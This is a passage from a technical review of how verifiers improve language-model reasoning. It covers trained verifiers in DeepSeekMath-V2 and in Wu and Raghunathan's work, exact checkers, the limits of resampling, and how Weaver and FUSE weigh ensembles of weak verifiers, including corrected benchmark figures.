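If the labels are the bottleneck, training the verifier should help. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* reports that adding self-verification to ordinary training improved accuracy across six maths benchmarks. Two other projects show in more detail how to train a verifier and what outside information that training requires.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write and check mathematical proofs in ordinary language. They first rewarded the verifier for matching the scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 that experts had given to a set of proofs. But a verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while reporting faults that weren't there, so they trained a "meta-verifier", also on expert ratings, to check whether the reported faults were real. Adding the meta-verifier's ratings to the reward raised the average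 quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, as rated by the meta-verifier itself, without making the verifier's scores less accurate.

The verifier's scores then served as the reward for a proof generator. The generator also had to assess its own proof, and about a quarter of its reward depended on how accurate that assessment was, so it received a higher reward for reporting a flaw than for omitting it.

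As the generator improved, its errors became harder to catch, so the verifier needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues got them by running the verifier many times on each new proof. If one analysis has a 10% chance of spotting a flaw, 30 independent analyses have a 96% chance of spotting it at least once. The meta-verifier then confirmed or dismissed the reported faults, producing labels from which the verifier could learn to catch such flaws in fewer attempts. This process replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, though it cannot catch a flaw that the verifier misses every time.

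The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Experts graded the proofs. These results relied on heavy computation, with 64 candidate proofs per problem, 64 analyses of each initial proof and up to 16 rounds of refinement. Shao and colleagues did not run the same training with a frozen verifier, so the scores do not show how much retraining the verifier contributed. Training also began with expert labels, so the model did not improve using only its own outputs.

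In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) replaced expert ratings with reference solutions. A model that can't find the flaw in an answer can often find it by comparing the answer with a correct solution. They gave one copy of Qwen3-8B the reference solution and trained a second copy to produce the same feedback without seeing the solution. They also rewarded the second copy for correct verdicts.

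In the first test, the generator was left unchanged and revised its answers over as many as 20 rounds of feedback from the trained verifier. Accuracy on hard maths problems reached 27.4%, compared with 20.6% with an untrained verifier. On the hardest science questions, it reached 21.0%, compared with 2.1% with an untrained verifier and 1.5% with none.

Wu and Raghunathan then trained the generator inside this feedback loop. They started from a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning, and rewarded it when its final revised answer matched the known answer. Its first-attempt accuracy on hard maths problems, before any feedback, rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. The same amount of extra ordinary reinforcement learning brought no gain.

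Most of that gain did not depend on the trained verifier. Averaged over the hard and hardest problems, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8% when the generator used its own untrained feedback, and to 31.2% with the trained verifier. The trained verifier made more difference after 20 rounds of revision, when accuracy was 43.3% with it and 39.4% with untrained feedback. All these runs used known answers for the reward, so they show that feedback can restart stalled training, but not that a closed loop can do so.

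### Exact checkers

For some tasks, a computer program can check answers exactly. In Absolute Zero, a 2025 method that Qi and colleagues include for comparison, a language model invents its own programming tasks and tries to solve them. A code executor runs the programs to confirm that the tasks are valid and to check the answers. The model trains on the resulting rewards, without human-written problems or labels.

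The closed-loop limit does not apply here because the reward depends on what the code does when it runs, not on the model's own assessment of its answer. The check rejects convincing mistakes as well as obvious ones, and continues to do so as the model improves. Each check can also provide information the model lacked. Qi and colleagues give no scores for the base model that Absolute Zero started from, so their results do not show how much it gains from these checks.

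Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle make the same kind of reward possible in mathematics by checking proofs written in a formal language. Shao and colleagues note that a proof that compiles is guaranteed to be correct. Seed-Prover, which writes formal proofs, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad.

Even an exact checker can't reward a right answer that the model never produces. It also checks only what someone has specified, so a faulty program can pass an incomplete set of tests, and a valid formal proof can establish a statement that mistranslates the original problem.

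## Can combining weak verifiers find the correct answers a model already produces?

Self-training can stall while Pass@K is still far above single-try accuracy. In that case, the right answers are already among the model's samples, and a better way of choosing among the samples would raise accuracy without further training.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, showed how often a model produces a correct answer that selection methods fail to pick. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 128 MATH problems 10,000 times each. At least one answer was correct on 82.9% of problems with 100 samples, and on 98.4% with 10,000. When they chose one answer by majority vote or with a reward model, the accuracy of the method that improved most over the same range rose from 40.5% to 41.4%.

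Majority voting returns the most common final answer, so extra samples help only when the right answer is the most common one. If a model gives the right answer 2% of the time and a particular wrong answer 30% of the time, more samples make voting more likely to pick the wrong one. A single verifier could in principle find the rare correct answers, but it may do worse than voting. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that majority voting beat picking the highest-scored answer, for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

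A program can run tests on every attempt at a coding task, but the tests can miss bugs. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, let models retry programming tasks until their code passed a benchmark's standard tests, then checked it against a much larger set. Passing solutions from weaker models failed the larger set more often. Retrying can't raise accuracy above the share of passing solutions that are correct. For some weak models, that share was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single try, so no number of attempts would let them match it.

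More attempts can make results worse, because the problems that need many attempts tend to be the hard ones, where a solution that passes the verifier is more likely to be wrong. When Stroebl and colleagues penalized each wrong solution that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation was free.

### Requiring every check to pass

Song and colleagues combined checks by keeping only the answers that passed all three of their non-tournament methods: multiple choice, reasoned yes/no and reasoned score. For Qwen-2 72B on GSM8K, the filtering gap was 2.1 to 2.5 points with one method and 3.65 with all three. For the 1.5B model, it rose from 5.3 points with the best single method to 7.6 with all three. The 0.5B model gained nothing from the combination because its two reasoned methods were nearly useless on their own.

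Combining weak verifiers helps when they make different mistakes. In the earlier example, a verifier that accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones raises accuracy from 40% to 64%. If two such verifiers err independently, 64% of right answers but only 9% of wrong ones pass both, which raises accuracy to 83%. If the second always agrees with the first, accuracy stays at 64%.

If every verifier must approve an answer, a single bad verifier can reject all the correct ones. A better rule would give more weight to the more accurate verifiers, but identifying them normally requires labelled answers.

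### How Weaver weighs its verifiers

Saad-Falcon and colleagues built Weaver to estimate the weights with very few labels. It uses up to 33 verifiers, some of them reward models and others language models prompted to judge answers. The method comes from weak supervision, a branch of statistics that combines many unreliable labels into better ones. It has five steps:

1. Rescale each verifier's scores to run from 0 to 1, since some reward models give unbounded scores and the judges only say yes or no.
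2. Turn each score into a yes or no vote, using a threshold chosen with a few labelled questions.
3. Drop verifiers that say yes or no to nearly everything. If between 20% and 80% of the answers are right, for example, Weaver drops any verifier whose share of yes votes falls outside that range.
4. Estimate how accurate each remaining verifier is from how often pairs of verifiers agree.
5. Combine the votes on each answer by Bayes' rule and return the answer most likely to be right.

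To illustrate the last step, suppose half of all answers are right. Verifier A accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, while B and C each accept 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Acceptance by A multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 90/20, or 4.5, and rejection multiplies them by 10/80, or 0.125. For B and C, the multipliers are 1.5 and 0.67.

An answer that only A accepts has odds of being correct of 4.5 × 0.67 × 0.67, or 2 to 1, which is a probability of 67%. An answer that only B and C accept has odds of 0.125 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 0.28 to 1, which is a probability of 22%. The second answer would win a plain vote, two votes to one.

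Step 4 is the clever part, because it finds these acceptance rates without knowing which answers are right. Let p be the share of answers that are right, which Weaver estimates from its labelled questions. Let a and b be the shares of right and wrong answers that a verifier accepts. If verifiers i and j err independently, then

P(both accept) − P(i accepts) × P(j accepts) = p(1−p)(aᵢ − bᵢ)(aⱼ − bⱼ)

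The left side is how much more often the two verifiers accept the same answer than they would by chance, and it needs no labels. Good verifiers agree more than chance because they are both tracking the truth. In the example, A and B both accept 31% of answers, against 27.5% by chance, an excess of 3.5 points. The excess is the same for A and C, and 1 point for B and C. Solving the three equations for A gives

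(a − b)² = (0.035 × 0.035) / (0.01 × 0.25) = 0.49

so a − b is 0.7, which matches 90% minus 20%. A accepts 55% of answers overall, and that fixes a and b separately. With more verifiers there are more equations than unknowns, and Weaver searches for the rates that fit them best.

The equations also have a mirror-image solution in which every verifier is worse than chance. Weaver therefore needs most of its verifiers to be better than chance, which is one reason it drops bad ones first. In one ablation with the 70B generator, dropping the extreme verifiers raised average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%.

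### When verifiers share errors

Steps 4 and 5 assume that the verifiers' votes are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether an answer is right, one verifier's vote doesn't help us predict another's. Verifiers trained on similar data probably violate this assumption.

In an extreme case, B and C always vote the same way. Both then accept the same 50% of answers, when by chance they would both accept only 25%. Putting that excess into the same equations gives a − b = 1 for B and C and 0.14 for A. By these estimates, the two poor verifiers are perfect and the good one is nearly useless. An answer that only B and C accept seems certain to be right, but the true probability is about 16%. The wrong rates also fit the observed agreement exactly, so the mistake can't be detected from the votes. Two copies among 33 verifiers would distort the estimates less, but a large block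 of similar judges could have much the same effect.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report an average correlation of about 0.03 between their verifiers' scores. A low average doesn't mean the verifiers are independent, because positive and negative correlations cancel out. In *FUSE*, Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked at right and wrong answers separately in the same data and found large positive and negative correlations between the reward models.

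Other panels of language-model judges share errors too. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of r, they provide about as much evidence as n / (1 + (n−1)r) independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), r was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, making them equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not eliminate the shared errors.

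Combining different verifiers works better than querying one verifier repeatedly. Repeated queries average out a verifier's random noise but not its consistent mistakes. On MMLU Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, the best single reward model in Saad-Falcon and colleagues' pool picked a right answer 81.8% of the time. Averaging its scores over five prompts raised this to 82.5%, while using the five most accurate reward models raised it to 87.3%.

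### Results, and a rerun

Saad-Falcon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer each question 100 times on four benchmarks: MATH500, a sample of MATH problems; GPQA Diamond, which has difficult science questions; college-level questions from MMLU; and MMLU Pro. The last three are multiple choice. On average, the first sample was right 68.4% of the time, majority voting reached 72.2% and Weaver reached 87.7%. Pass@100 was 91.9%, so the selection gap was 19.7 points with majority voting and 4.2 with Weaver. For comparison, o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, scored 86.7% with one answer per question.

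Some of these figures are wrong. Lee and colleagues reran Weaver's published code on its published data and found several typos in the paper's tables. On GPQA Diamond, Weaver scored 64.1%, not 72.1%, and Pass@100 was 75.3%, not 81.0%. The original paper partly supports the correction, because the curve fitted to Weaver's results on this benchmark levels off at 67%. The table gives the rerun's figures, with averages over the four benchmarks.

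| Method | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | 78.0% | 42.3% | 82.6% | 69.9% | 68.2% |
| Majority vote | 82.4% | 49.5% | 84.1% | 74.4% | 72.6% |
| Plain average of verifiers | 92.4% | 57.6% | 92.4% | 87.0% | 82.4% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 64.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% | 85.7% |
| FUSE | 92.8% | 64.4% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 85.7% |
| Pass@100 | 98.6% | 75.3% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 90.5% |

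The correction puts Weaver a point below o3-mini instead of a point above it. Weaver still improves greatly on the first sample, but most of the gain doesn't come from its weights. Averaging all the verifiers' scores without weighting them gains about 14 points, and Weaver adds about 3 more. The original paper's main table doesn't show this because its unweighted baseline, which scores 69.1%, averages only ten reward models, chosen by their rank on a public leaderboard.

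FUSE, Lee and colleagues' method, matches Weaver here without using labels. Like Weaver, it estimates each verifier's accuracy from how the verifiers agree, but it first adjusts their yes/no thresholds to make the votes as independent as possible. If verifiers err independently, certain ratios between three-way and two-way agreement must be equal, so FUSE can use the spread of those ratios to measure how far the votes are from independent. FUSE can also estimate the verifiers' accuracy separately for each question, whereas Weaver uses one set of estimates for a whole benchmark.

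That difference matters when the questions are varied. With the 70B generator, on a mixture of 100 questions from each of five benchmarks, Weaver scored 78.3%, which was below plain averaging at 79.4%, while FUSE scored 81.8%.

Results are less encouraging on harder tests with newer models. Lee and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro Preview answer 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam 50 times each, and used seven verifiers, including GPT-5.2, to judge the answers. The researchers kept only questions that Gemini had answered correctly at least once, so an oracle verifier would score close to 100%. An answer chosen at random was right 52.1% of the time. Weaver scored slightly lower, at 51.2%. FUSE did best with 54.3%, but still achieved very little of the possible gain. This fits the earlier finding that verifiers struggle with strong generators' mistakes.

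On 123 olympiad-style maths problems, with a smaller open model as the generator, Weaver raised accuracy from 53.3% to 62.1%. Plain averaging did better, at 63.8%. The nine verifiers were similar in quality and nearly independent, so weighting them differently could help little.

### Lucky guesses in Pass@K

Weaver seems to leave far more room for improvement with a smaller generator. With Llama 3.1 8B and verifiers of similar size, Saad-Falcon and colleagues report an average of 70.0% against a Pass@100 of 97.4%, a selection gap of 27 points. (The rerun lowers Weaver's MATH500 score from 80.0% to 74.8%, which would bring the average down to 68.7%.)

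Much of that gap may come from lucky guesses. Someone who guesses at random on a four-option question has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries, and is almost certain to be right at least once in a hundred. On GPQA Diamond, the 8B model's Pass@100 is 95.0% in the rerun, while the much stronger 70B model's is 75.3%. The 8B model scores higher because its answers vary more and eventually include the right letter, while the 70B model is more likely to repeat the same wrong one. On MATH500, which has no options to guess from, the two models are almost level, at 99.2% and 98.6%.

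On multiple-choice tests, a sample can reach the right letter through faulty reasoning. A verifier that rejects such a sample has judged the reasoning correctly, but the rejection still adds to the selection gap unless the verifier chooses another sample with the right answer. On these tests, Pass@K with a large K is therefore a poor estimate of what a model can solve, and a selection gap of zero is not a sensible target.

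### What Weaver costs in labels and computation

Weaver needs a small number of labels. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used about 1% of each benchmark's questions, typically 5 to 10, to estimate the share of right answers and set thresholds. Each question comes with 100 answers, so five questions supply 500 labelled answers. The researchers also excluded reward models that ranked answers no better than chance on the benchmarks' training sets, which also requires labels.

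It is unclear whether 1% of the labels is enough. In one ablation, average accuracy was 79.0% with a fixed threshold, 84.5% with 1% of the labels, and 87.5% with 5% or more. In another, accuracy reached 87.5% with only 1%. The captions suggest that the first ablation varies the number of labels used to estimate the share of correct answers, while the second varies the number used to set thresholds, which might explain the difference. But the gain reported in the text for the 1% sample is 8.4 points, and the first ablation reaches a gain of that size only at 5%.

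Computation is a bigger problem, because every verifier has to read every answer. To reduce it, Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's probability that an answer is right. They report that it keeps 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy and cuts verification compute by 99.97%. Total compute falls by less, about 97%, because the 70B model still has to write 100 answers to each question.

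This small verifier is also specific to its benchmark. Its main result comes from training on 80% of a benchmark's questions and testing on the rest, so the full set of verifiers must first score answers to most of the questions. On MATH500, it scored 91.4% when trained on 80% of the questions but 78.4% when trained on 5%, barely above the 78.0% for a first sample.

### Better selection with outside help

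Weaver shows that a group of imperfect verifiers can find many right answers that voting misses. This is not self-improvement, because the generator's parameters never change and it is no more accurate on its next single try. Nearly all the verifiers are other models, and many of the reward models among them were trained on human preferences. Some are also larger than "weak" suggests. Saad-Falcon and colleagues' abstract describes an ensemble of models with 70 billion parameters or fewer, but Lee and colleagues list a Llama judge with 405 billion among the verifiers in the published data.

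The same experiments included a test closer to self-improvement, in which the generator checked its own 100 answers. It rewrote each solution as a formal argument, looked for errors step by step and compared the candidates. With this procedure, Llama 3.3 70B scored 78.1% on MATH500, 43.1% on GPQA Diamond, 82.0% on MMLU College and 69.5% on MMLU Pro, all within a point of its first-sample accuracy.
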